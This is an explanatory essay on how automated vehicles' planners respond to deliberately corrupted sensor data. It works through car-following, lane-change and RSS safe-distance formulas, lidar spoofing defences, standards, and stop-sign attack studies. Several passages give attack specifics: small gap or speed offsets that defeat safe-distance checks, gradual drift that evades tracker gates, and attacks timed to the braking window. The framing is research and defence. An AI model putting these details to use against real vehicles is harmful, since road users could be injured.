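# Vehicle decision-making and control under adversarial observations

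## How driving systems turn perceived states into decisions

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Cameras, radar, lidar (a laser range-finder) and satellite positioning supply measurements. Programs turn these into an estimate of where everything is and how fast it is moving, and planning programs use that estimate to choose a manoeuvre. Engineers have worked for decades on making the estimate accurate. They have spent less time on how a vehicle should respond when someone deliberately corrupts it, and researchers disagree about the answer. Some would protect the sensors and leave the planning unchanged. Others would plan for the worst error within a stated bound, train the driving software against a simulated attacker, or detect the corruption and bring the car to a controlled stop. Still others would drop the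 intermediate estimate and drive directly from sensor data.

The disagreement exists because most planners and controllers treat the estimated state of the road as if it were the actual state. This approach comes from respectable mathematics, and there are some good practical reasons for it.

### From sensors to brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Real systems usually have more stages. When a car follows another on a motorway, its sensors return pixels, radar echoes and clouds of range points. Perception software detects the other vehicle in this data and estimates its distance, while localisation software works out where the car itself sits in its lane. Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next, turning noisy distances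 into a smoother position and a speed. Prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future. Planning decides whether to follow, brake or change lanes, and draws a trajectory. Control turns the trajectory into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. The car's movement then changes what the sensors measure next. A test that includes this feedback is called a closed-loop test.

The *true state* is the actual positions, speeds and accelerations of the vehicle and the traffic around it. The *perceived state* is the estimate of the true state that perception and localisation pass to the planner. In a conventional design, no later stage measures the car ahead again. If the true gap to that car is 27 m and the planner receives 30.5 m, then prediction, planning and control all use 30.5 m until the next update, and beyond it if that update carries the same error.

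An *adversarial observation* is an observation that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so as to make the decision worse. To state the limits, researchers begin with a *threat model*: what the attacker knows, can change and wants. One attacker might be able to offset a radar's distance reading while knowing nothing about the planner. Another might know the planner's code in full but have access only to the radio messages that nearby cars broadcast. From the threat model follows a *perturbation set*, the set of false observations that the attacker can produce from a given true state. For a true gap $s$ and an error of at most $\epsilon$, it is

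$$\mathcal{B}(s)=\{\hat{s} : |\hat{s}-s|\le \epsilon\}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. With a budget of 3.5 m and a true gap of 27 m, the attacker can make the planner receive any gap from 23.5 m to 30.5 m.

*Physical feasibility* has two senses here. A response is physically feasible if it stays within tyre grip, actuator limits and the geometry of how a car can move. If a planner responds to a suspected attack by commanding braking at 15 m/s², the response is infeasible because ordinary tyres on an ordinary road cannot brake that hard. A false observation is physically feasible if a real attack could produce it. The set above allows the reported gap to change from 3.5 m too short to 3.5 m too long between two frames 0.1 s apart, as if the lead car had moved 7 m relative to the follower at 70 m/s. Such a sequence is easy to simulate, but it is doubtful that any attacker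 could get it through a working tracker.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Fung and colleagues, 2025) points out that driving agents combine learned models with controller logic and custom modules. Many earlier studies had shown that an attacker can mislead the learned models, but left it unclear whether the resulting errors pass through the rest of the system and make the car drive harmfully.

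### Certainty equivalence and its limits

In control theory, *certainty equivalence* means choosing the action that would be best if the state estimate were exactly true. This is provably optimal for one class of problems.

The class has three ingredients: the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Write $x_t$ for the true state at time $t$, $u_t$ for the control input and $y_t$ for the measurement:

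$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t.$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed and known, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are independent Gaussian noise with zero mean. The designer wants to minimise the expected sum of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, where the first term penalises deviation from the target and the second penalises control effort. If the controller could measure $x_t$ directly, the best input would be $u_t=-Kx_t$, for a gain matrix $K$ that the designer can compute in advance. Because the controller receives only $y_t$, a Kalman filter recursively computes $\hat{x}_t$, the mean of the state given all the measurements so far. The optimal input is then $u_t=-K\hat{x}_t$, with the same $K$.

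The reason fits in one line of algebra. The future cost from a state $x$ has the form $x^\top Px$ plus a constant. Let $e=x-\hat{x}$ be the estimation error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[x^\top Px\mid y]=\hat{x}^\top P\hat{x}+2\hat{x}^\top P\,\mathbb{E}[e\mid y]+\mathbb{E}[e^\top Pe\mid y].$$

The middle term is zero because $\hat{x}$ is the conditional mean, so the error averages out. The last term does not depend on the control because the filter accounts for the control input, which shifts the true state and the estimate by the same amount and cancels out of $e$. Control can therefore reduce only $\hat{x}^\top P\hat{x}$, and minimising it is the same problem as controlling a fully observed state. By this *separation principle*, engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller for a perfectly known state separately, and the combination is optimal.

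The argument fails at the middle term when an attacker chooses the error, because the error's conditional mean need not be zero. An attacker who knows $\hat{x}$ and $P$ can choose $e$ to make $2\hat{x}^\top Pe$ as large as the budget permits. The filter offers little protection. A Kalman filter tuned for zero-mean noise will absorb a constant offset in measured position into its estimate, and once the filter has settled, the offset leaves no residual to detect. The attacker can also time the error to the manoeuvre, so that it depends on what the controller is about to do. None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the errors are noise rather than chosen by an attacker.

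Even without an attacker, an optimal controller is not guaranteed to be robust. The lecture notes *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, list the attractions of linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design as an automated procedure, tidy formulas, an absolute standard of performance, and a record of use in aircraft and the space programme, where good models were often available. They also note that when the controller can observe the full state, the system stays stable even if its loop gain falls by up to half or rises without limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such stability margins are guaranteed once a Kalman filter estimates the state.

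Doyle proved that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, using a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. When the weight on state errors and the intensity of the process noise are both 9,600 and the other weights are one, the optimal controller goes unstable if the loop gain rises by more than about 0.01 per cent. Doyle framed this as a modelling error in the strength of the actuator, but in a loop with one input and one output, extra gain has the same effect on stability wherever it enters. A sensor that reads too high by the same percentage would therefore also make the loop unstable. These settings are extreme and many LQG designs are robust, but without a general guarantee, designers have to check the margins of each controller.

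Motorway driving does not satisfy the premises of the separation principle, because tyre forces saturate, lane changes are discrete choices, and a quadratic penalty on distance poorly represents the harm of a collision. Certainty equivalence therefore entered automated driving as a working assumption, without the proof that originally justified it.

### Why engineers keep the assumption

The most obvious reason to separate perception from planning is division of labour. If the perceived state is the agreed interface, one group can improve the object detector and another the planner, and each can test its part alone. *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly separates the quality of driving decisions from the failure to see hazards, and notes that there is no standard way to measure decision quality.

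Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye make the most careful case for separating sensing from planning. They want the probability of a fatal accident to be $10^{-9}$ per hour of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving them again. They argue that sensing avoids this problem because engineers can check a detector offline against recorded scenes with known contents, but that planning can't be checked this way because other drivers react to what the car does. They therefore define *nominal safety* as whether the vehicle makes safe decisions assuming that its hardware and software run without error, and they build their safety model to address that question.

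"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" models sensing errors statistically and estimates that validation needs around $10^5$ hours of data. The estimate is this low because at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any one object, so a dangerous miss requires two simultaneous failures. Independence is a reasonable goal for random faults, but an attacker who can shift both channels together removes it, and the estimate no longer holds.

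Another reason is that theorems about collisions are hard to prove even when the cars' positions and speeds are simply variables in the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the Mobileye model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete choices with continuous motion, and proves the absence of collisions in the longitudinal direction. The software then carries the proof over to compiled code. The result is substantial, but it concerns how cars move under certain control choices. Adding a sensor that an opponent controls would require a different model and a harder theorem.

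Finally, simulators routinely give planners the true state. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) presents the inner loop of a typical traffic simulator, which sorts the vehicles by lane, computes each one's acceleration, carries out lane changes and then updates positions, usually every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The loop has no sensor, and the gap used in the acceleration formula is the position of the car ahead minus the follower's position and a vehicle length. This is useful for studying traffic jams, and Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, prefer such models partly because each car's position and velocity are available for comparison with roadside detectors. Kesting and his co-authors acknowledge that their drivers are rational agents programmed to avoid collisions. They write that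 a study of traffic safety would have to describe the driver's perception and reaction with all their weaknesses, for which there was still no general approach in 2008. Researchers who later used these models to test automated vehicles also adopted their assumption of perfect perception.

### A car-following law

The intelligent driver model (IDM) of Treiber and colleagues computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ and the approach rate $\Delta v$, which is positive when the follower is closing in:

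$$\dot{v}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable braking rate, $T$ a desired time gap and $s_0$ the distance kept at a standstill. The first two terms in the bracket push the car towards its desired speed. The third makes it brake as the gap shrinks relative to the desired gap $s^*$. For a "normal" driver, Kesting and colleagues set these parameters to 120 km/h, 1.4 m/s², 2.0 m/s², 1.5 s and 2 m, respectively.

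When two cars are travelling at 25 m/s with a true gap of 27 m, the law brakes the following car at about 2.0 m/s². If the gap is reported as 30.5 m, the braking falls to 1.4 m/s², but the car still slows and the gap still opens. With a constant offset of 3.5 m, the car would settle about 44 m behind the lead car instead of 48 m, a difference few drivers would notice. The same offset matters much more at a traffic light, where the law brakes the car to stop 2 m behind the reported position of the bumper ahead. That stopping point is 1.5 m past the real bumper, so the car makes contact at low speed before it has finished stopping.

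Errors in speed matter more than errors in distance. At 25 m/s, each 1 m/s of error in the approach rate changes the desired gap by about 7.5 m. If the follower is 48 m behind a car that is 2 m/s slower, the control law gives braking of 0.8 m/s². If the speeds are perceived as equal, the computed acceleration is nearly zero and the follower keeps closing the gap.

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing argue that their model does not crash because its braking corrects itself. A car approaching a standing obstacle at speed $v$ and distance $s$ needs a constant deceleration of at least $b_k=v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. The model brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$, where $b$ is the comfortable deceleration. This is gentler than necessary when $b_k$ is below $b$ and harder than necessary when $b_k$ is above it, so the deceleration always moves back towards $b$. Every step of this argument uses the true distance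 $s$.

### A lane-change rule

A car-following law turns an error in the gap into a somewhat different acceleration. A lane-change rule has to say yes or no. The best-known simple one is MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, express both the usefulness of a lane and the risk of moving into it as longitudinal accelerations, which a car-following model such as the IDM supplies. In the notation of *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024), the driver changes lanes if

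$$\tilde{a}_c-a_c+p\,(\tilde{a}_n-a_n+\tilde{a}_o-a_o)>\Delta a_{th}.$$

The subscript $c$ denotes the car considering the lane change, $n$ its new follower and $o$ its old one. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The politeness factor $p$ sets the weight given to the two followers' accelerations, from zero for a driver who ignores them to one for a driver who weighs them equally with his own. The threshold $\Delta a_{th}$ prevents changes for a trivial gain. A separate safety condition forbids the change if the new follower would have to brake harder than about 4 m/s².

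The rule computes every acceleration from perceived gaps and speeds. If the car is traveling at 25 m/s and the would-be follower in the next lane is approaching at 28 m/s, the safety condition with the normal parameters requires a gap of at least 37.7 m behind the car. A true gap of 35 m fails because the follower would have to brake at about 4.8 m/s². If an attacker makes that gap appear to be 38.5 m, it passes. The attacker could instead leave the perceived gap unchanged and understate the follower's speed by 1 m/s. This reduces the required gap to 31.7 m, so the lane change goes ahead.

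An attacker can also exploit the incentive condition. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) points out that this condition doubles as the safety check for the lane-changing car itself, because a dangerously close new leader makes $\tilde{a}_c$ strongly negative. If the perceived state places that leader too far ahead, the same error makes the lane change appear beneficial and removes the car's protection.

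### The safe-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye model, is the clearest case of all, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it to guarantee something. It translates a driver's legal duty of care into formulas. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and the rule requires a safe distance defined by a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. During a response time $\rho$ the car behind may still accelerate, at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$, and after that it brakes at no less than $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ until it stops. With $v_r$ for the rear car's speed and $v_f$ for the front car's, the smallest safe gap is

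$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\max,\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}\right]_+ .$$

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. The subscript plus replaces a negative result with zero. An inductive proof shows that a rear car that responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe never hits the front car, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed.

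Let both cars travel at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response, own braking of 6 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 m plus 0.25 m during the response and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs $26^2/12\approx 56.3$ m to stop. The front car stops in $25^2/16\approx 39.1$ m. The safe gap is

$$12.5+0.25+56.3-39.1\approx 30.0\ \text{m}.$$

Now let the true gap be 27 m and let the perceived state contain 30.5 m. The check passes, and the car may carry on as it was. The lead car brakes hard and comes to rest after 39.1 m, so the rear car has $27+39.1=66.1$ m of road. It uses 12.75 m in the response and has 53.3 m left for braking. Its speed when it reaches the lead car is

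$$\sqrt{26^2-2\times 6\times 53.3}\approx 6\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 22 km/h, into a stationary vehicle. The attacker needed an error of 3.5 m. An error in speed would do as well: overstate the lead car's speed by 1 m/s and the required gap falls to 26.8 m, so that even a correctly measured 27 m passes.

The crash is the worst case that the rule permits, and milder assumptions avoid it. If the rear car held its speed during the response, it would stop about 1.5 m short of the lead car. It would also stop in time if it accelerated but then braked at a little over 6.3 m/s². But the formula is meant to guarantee that the car can stop in time even in the worst case, and the false gap removes that guarantee.

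A steady offset is harder to correct than ordinary sensor noise because averaging does not remove it. A single reading of 30.5 m, with a random error of 2 m standard deviation and no other information, leaves roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true gap is under 30.0 m. But readings that have not been tampered with scatter around the true gap, so a tracker averages out the noise within a second or so.

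Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua discuss what happens if the parameters are wrong, and they want regulators to set the values. Assuming that the car ahead can brake harder makes the model safer but the driving more timid. At the extreme, the model treats every car ahead as stationary, and the safe gap in this example grows to 69 m. But the parameters describe how other road users may behave, so no choice of them, short of that wasteful caution, compensates for an error in the perceived gap.

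### The problem as the Wisconsin report states it

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a research problem in *Security Defense of Transportation Networks against Cyberattacks*. The University of Wisconsin–Madison team completed this final report in March 2026 with US Department of Transportation funding. It concerns connected and automated vehicles, which use radio messages from other cars and the roadside as well as their own sensors. According to its problem statement, most control and monitoring systems for such vehicles "implicitly assume that perceived traffic states accurately represent the surrounding environment." The statement offers no survey to support "most". The IDM, MOBIL and the RSS distance rule all fit the description, although the work on RSS deals with random sensing errors elsewhere.

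Kim and colleagues argue that when the assumption fails, an attack can change what the vehicle decides without causing any visible system failure. Small changes in perceived speeds or gaps may shift the boundary between one decision and another, and the resulting manoeuvre may disturb the traffic behind. They use the lane change as their representative case because it depends heavily on gaps and relative speeds. Their model of it uses eleven variables, including the speeds of four vehicles and the gaps to the leader and follower in the target lane, and they assume that onboard sensing or radio messages can supply them all. A falsified value may trigger a lane change too early or prevent one that the traffic warrants. Jamming can have a similar effect by holding back updates, so the vehicle decides on stale data.

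The statement identifies two problems: detecting attacks and making decisions during them. Detection is hard because human and automated drivers vary so much in normal traffic that a maliciously induced manoeuvre can look like an ordinary one. To address this, the team built an anomaly detector that combines a model of driver interaction with a neural network. Decision-making is hard because many existing frameworks assume reliable perception and have no provision for driving on corrupted information, even when somebody suspects an attack. The team therefore trains a lane-change policy against an adversary. They require any such policy to account explicitly for adversarial observations "while maintaining physical feasibility and safety."

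## The case for keeping the planner and securing perception

Kim and colleagues address adversarial observations by changing the driving policy. The opposite view is that engineers should leave the policy as it is and work on making its inputs dependable.

### Why leave the planner alone

Suppose an attacker can make the planner receive a gap of 30.5 m whether the true gap is 27 m or 30.5 m. The planner then has to act the same way in both cases, braking in both or in neither. Better planning software can't fix this, because the planner never receives the information that distinguishes the two cases. That information may still exist one stage earlier, in the radar echo, the camera image or the last few seconds of lidar returns. Perception software discards most of it when it reduces the scene to a list of positions and speeds, so perception is the natural place to catch the error.

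The planner could still assume the worst to stay safe, but this quickly makes driving impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car waiting to join a road where a building blocks the view. If the car assumes that a hidden vehicle may be approaching at any speed, it can never pull out. Their model therefore lets it assume a limit on the hidden vehicle's speed. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, raises the same objection to a car that assumes every vehicle ahead can brake like a race car, since its following distance would become too long to be useful.

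Both examples concern the behaviour of other road users and apply only partly to sensor errors. In the safe-distance formula, allowing for a gap error of 3.5 m adds only 3.5 m to the required gap. The objection is much stronger when the error has no known limit, because a planner that allowed for an invisible vehicle anywhere on the road could not move.

The fixed interface between perception and planning lets engineers test each part alone and specify how accurate perception must be, such as a gap error below 1 m in all but a stated fraction of hours. They can then prove the planner safe on the assumption that perception meets that requirement. After a crash, investigators can compare the logged perceived state with the true one to tell which module failed, which is harder to do with a policy trained to treat its inputs as possibly false.

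### Which sensing errors count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge a sensing error by its effect on the decision. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the planner's score for action $a$ in true state $s$, and let $\pi(\hat{s})$ be the action it picks from the perceived state. Perception is good enough if

$$\Pr\left[\,Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))\ \ge\ Q(s,\pi(s))-\epsilon\,\right]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the loss in decision quality that the designer tolerates, and $\delta$ is how often a larger loss may occur. Their example is a car at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the side of the road. A position error of 5 m, little more than 3 per cent of the distance, is enough to confuse the two cases. By contrast, Weast points out that missing an object 50 m off the road does not affect the driving,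 and he would not count it as a failure.

That criterion deals with comfort. For safety, the RSS paper singles out two mistakes. In a *safety-critical miss*, the sensing system classifies a dangerous situation as safe. In a *safety-critical ghost*, it classifies a safe situation as dangerous, and the car may brake hard at speed with another vehicle close behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect ordinary measurement errors to cause few of these mistakes, because a planner designed for comfort keeps well clear of unsafe distances. The earlier car-following figures support this. At 25 m/s the IDM settles at a gap of 48 m, whereas the safe-distance formula requires 30.0 m, so an error of 3.5 m uses up about a fifth of the 18 m margin. But an attacker can wait until the margin is gone, for instance just after another car has cut in.

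The definition has a second weakness against attackers. Its probability is defined over a distribution of scenes that the designers build from recordings of human driving. Attacks are not drawn from that distribution, so a detector could meet its $\delta$ on every recording and still fail each time someone shines a laser at it.

### Multiplying small failure rates

The main engineering answer to sensing errors is redundancy. Weast distinguishes sensors that merely overlap from channels that can each drive the car alone. If software merges camera, radar and lidar into one picture of the road, mud on the camera lens may spoil the whole picture. He prefers one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. If each fails dangerously once in $10^4$ hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

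$$10^{-4}\times 10^{-4}=10^{-8}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate $10^4$ hours per channel within months, but nobody could demonstrate $10^8$ hours directly. Weast describes the result as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours for human drivers makes it 2,000 times safer.

Two channels leave open what the car does when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports danger, a miss needs two failures but a ghost needs only one, so the ghost rate doubles. Weast regards ghosts as mainly a matter of comfort, so long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take them more seriously and use three subsystems with a majority vote. Let each subsystem have a miss probability of at most $p$ per hour, and likewise for ghosts. They do not require full independence. For any two subsystems they assume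 that

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le c\,\Pr[\text{first fails}]\,\Pr[\text{second fails}],$$

where $c=1$ covers the independent case. The vote goes wrong only if at least two subsystems fail together. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of a miss is at most $3cp^2$, and the chance of a miss or a ghost is at most $6cp^2$. For a target of $10^{-9}$ with $c=1$, each subsystem needs $p\approx1.3\times10^{-5}$, or one failure of each kind in about 77,000 hours. This is where their validation figure of around $10^5$ comes from.

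Everything now depends on $c$. Suppose that some shared cause, such as a calibration error or a bug in a common software library, makes two subsystems miss together once in ten million hours. That is over a thousand years of continuous driving. The combined rate is then about

$$6p^2+10^{-7}\approx 1.01\times10^{-7},$$

a hundred times the target. Making every subsystem ten times more reliable would bring this down by only one per cent, because the shared cause remains.

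Testing for $10^5$ hours cannot reveal the problem either. Testers should expect a given pair to miss together about 0.00002 times in that period if $c=1$, and about 0.02 times if $c=1{,}000$. They will almost certainly see no joint failure either way, yet $c=1{,}000$ raises the bound to $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is the paper's fatality rate for human drivers. The test can establish $p$, but the independence of the subsystems remains a matter of engineering judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that fog, heavy rain and snow degrade both cameras and lidar. They argue, plausibly for weather, that a camera would tend to miss objects while a lidar would detect false ones in the droplets, so the two would seldom make the same mistake.

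Attacking just one of the three subsystems makes the vote much more likely to fail. If the attack makes that subsystem miss a vehicle, the vote fails when either of the other two also misses it. The chance of that is about $2p$, or $2.6\times10^{-5}$ per hour, compared with $3p^2$, or $5\times10^{-10}$, without the attack. The car is still fairly safe, but failure is about 50,000 times more likely while the attack lasts. An attacker who controls two subsystems decides the vote, regardless of the failure rates. Even if the subsystems have separate sensors, an attacker may reach all of them by corrupting a clock, map or in-car network that they share.

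### Fusion and tracking as defences

Combining sensors serves two purposes that are easy to run together, accuracy and protection. For accuracy, a common method of *sensor fusion* averages the measurements and weights each by the inverse of its variance. Take a lidar whose distance error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and a radar with 0.5 m. The weights are in the ratio 100 to 4. If an attacker shifts the lidar reading by 3.5 m, the fused gap is wrong by

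$$\frac{100}{104}\times 3.5\approx 3.4\ \text{m}.$$

The radar hardly helps, because the method gives nearly all the weight to the more precise instrument. Comparing the two readings works far better. Their difference should have a standard deviation of about 0.5 m, so a disagreement of 3.5 m is seven standard deviations out. This is enough to tell that something is wrong, but not which of the two sensors to believe.

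Tracking software can reject readings as well as smooth them. It predicts the next gap from the previous position and speed, and a *gate* discards readings that fall too far from the prediction. The tracker can carry an object through a single missed frame, and it would normally reject a sudden jump of 3.5 m. But an attacker who can control the offset precisely could increase it by 5 cm per frame. At ten frames a second, the error would reach 3.5 m after seven seconds without a sudden jump, and the tracker would overestimate the lead car's speed by 0.5 m/s.

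A radar measures relative speed directly from the Doppler shift, so measurements from a sufficiently precise one would contradict the drifting lidar distance. This is a simple *physical-consistency check*, which requires the change in distance to agree with the speed. To stay hidden, the attacker must falsify both quantities so that they match. Each further check adds another condition, and whether a real attacker can meet them all depends on equipment and access.

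### A lidar defence based on occlusion

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) built a defence on the fact that solid objects block light. They assumed an attacker who shines laser light into a car's lidar and adds up to 200 false points, so that the car perceives a vehicle 5 to 8 m ahead and brakes hard. A real vehicle at that distance returns about 2,000 points. Earlier work had shown that 60 false points could be enough to fool one detector, and Sun and colleagues wanted to know why so few could work.

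Researchers suspected that detectors had learned to accept a sparse cluster of lidar points as a car without checking whether distance or an obstruction explained the missing points. To test this, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI, a public set of road recordings, and moved them to just in front of the lidar, with nothing in between. Three detectors of different designs still recognised every one as a car, and their confidence barely changed. An attack based on this weakness succeeded over 80 per cent of the time against all three detectors when it used more than 60 points. It also worked more often as training improved the detectors' ordinary accuracy, which is a problem for certifying perception by its score on recorded scenes.

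The first defence, CARLO, checks each vehicle that a detector reports. A real vehicle blocks the laser beams, so few points should return from behind it, whereas most beams pass through a fake one to the road or buildings beyond. CARLO first counts the points behind the reported vehicle, which takes about 5 ms and is enough to classify the clear cases. For the doubtful ones, it divides the vehicle's bounding box into small cells and calculates the share that the beams crossed unobstructed. On average, CARLO takes 8.5 ms per vehicle. It cut the attack's mean success rate to 5.5 per cent, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence did not defeat it.

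The second defence builds the same physics into the detector. Sun and colleagues first tried two existing designs that combine the sensor's view of the lidar points, where occlusion is easier to see, with an overhead or three-dimensional view. Neither helped, because the networks relied mostly on the overhead or three-dimensional view. Their own design, sequential view fusion, has a network label the points in the sensor's view first, then passes those labels to the detector. This lowered the attack's success rate to about 2.3 per cent but also reduced the detector's accuracy somewhat.

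These results are strong, but they cover only one kind of attack, and most of the tests used false points that the researchers inserted digitally into recordings. The researchers produced only two finely controlled attack patterns with real lasers, in a laboratory, and no car drove using the output. The success rates apply to single frames. If frames were independent, a rate of 5.5 per cent at ten frames a second would let a ghost through about once every two seconds, and a tracker that waits for several detections in a row would remove most of those. But successive frames are very alike, so they are probably not independent.

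CARLO checks only vehicles that a detector has already reported, so it cannot restore a real one that an attacker has hidden. It also occasionally rejects real vehicles. In the paper's tests, all the real vehicles it rejected were at least 40 m away, which according to the paper is too far to affect immediate driving. That is reasonable in town, but in the earlier RSS example, a car travelling at 25 m/s needed a gap of 69 m to a stationary car.

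Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their defences are not guaranteed to work. They see no way for a detector to tell a fake vehicle from a real one if an attacker could inject around 1,500 well-placed points, and they recommend emergency braking in that case. Braking is probably the right response to an apparent obstacle 6 m ahead, but it is also what the attacker wanted.

### What the rules require

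Standards for road vehicles separate perception limits from attacks. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. The manufacturer has to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test for them, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers. Under that standard, manufacturers analyse threats over the vehicle's whole life and rate each by its impact and the attack's feasibility. A spoofed lidar return is relevant to both standards, since the attacker exploits a weakness in perception that an ISO 21448 analysis might have found first. The feasibility ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 are also not failure rates, so one cannot multiply them as Weast multiplies failure rates.

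ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, is binding in countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to have an approved cybersecurity management system and to show, for each vehicle type, that they have assessed and treated the risks. Its list of threats includes spoofed satellite-positioning signals and spoofed vehicle-to-vehicle messages.

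The newest rules address automated driving itself. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 as two parallel texts under different treaties (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to write into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, provides for type approval that other participating countries recognise. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027, six months after the depositary notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

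Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The wording on perception is general. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes the draft global regulation as saying that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. It adds that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no particular technology. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, says the global regulation treats cybersecurity as a lifelong responsibility, consistent with Regulation 155. A manufacturer could therefore build its safety case on redundant channels and an unchanged planner, but it would have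 to persuade an authority that the channels fail independently, with no prescribed failure rate to measure them against.

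## Whether corrupted sensor data changes what the vehicle does

The worked examples so far put a false gap directly into a planner's formulas, which assumes that the error would reach the planner and last long enough to matter. Engineers have little reason to change the planner unless this happens often, in which case the planner needs a way to cope with errors that perception misses.

A *component-level effect* is an error in one module's output, such as a detector missing a sign. A *system-level effect* is a change in what the vehicle does on the road, such as driving past the sign. Most of the evidence is about component-level effects because researchers can count missed signs from video, whereas a system-level test needs a whole driving system and somewhere to run it.

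### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

The best evidence for scepticism comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They studied printed patterns that make a camera-based detector miss a stop sign. They found that earlier papers on such patterns had measured only how often the detector failed in single frames.

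The researchers tested three published attacks on four detectors, three of which were versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from the road, and counted how often each detector found the sign at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They then ran a driving system in a closed-loop simulator, using a tracker, the lane-following planner from Baidu Apollo (an open-source driving system) and standard controllers. The simulator supplied correct detections of the sign, and the researchers randomly deleted some of them to match the miss rate they had measured at each distance.

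The most effective attack made the detector it targeted miss the stop sign in 71.2 per cent of cases. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph) for each combination of attack and detector.

The misses were in the wrong place to do harm. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, one attack on YOLOv3 still left the detector finding it in 90.4 per cent of frames. With Apollo's settings, a tracker starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is

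$$0.096^6\approx 8\times10^{-7}.$$

The car had therefore registered the sign well before it had to brake, and it was very unlikely to lose it again.

The figure of 71.2 per cent also overstates the effect of altering the sign. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five stretches beyond 20 m the detector, YOLOv2, never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, an unaltered stop sign would score 66 per cent. Between 10 and 15 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

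Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. They concentrated the pattern's effect on the stretch of road from where the detector could first see the sign to the last point where the car could still stop. In the six combinations of detector and speed at which the car always obeyed an unaltered sign, it disobeyed the altered one in 43 of 60 runs, or about 70%.

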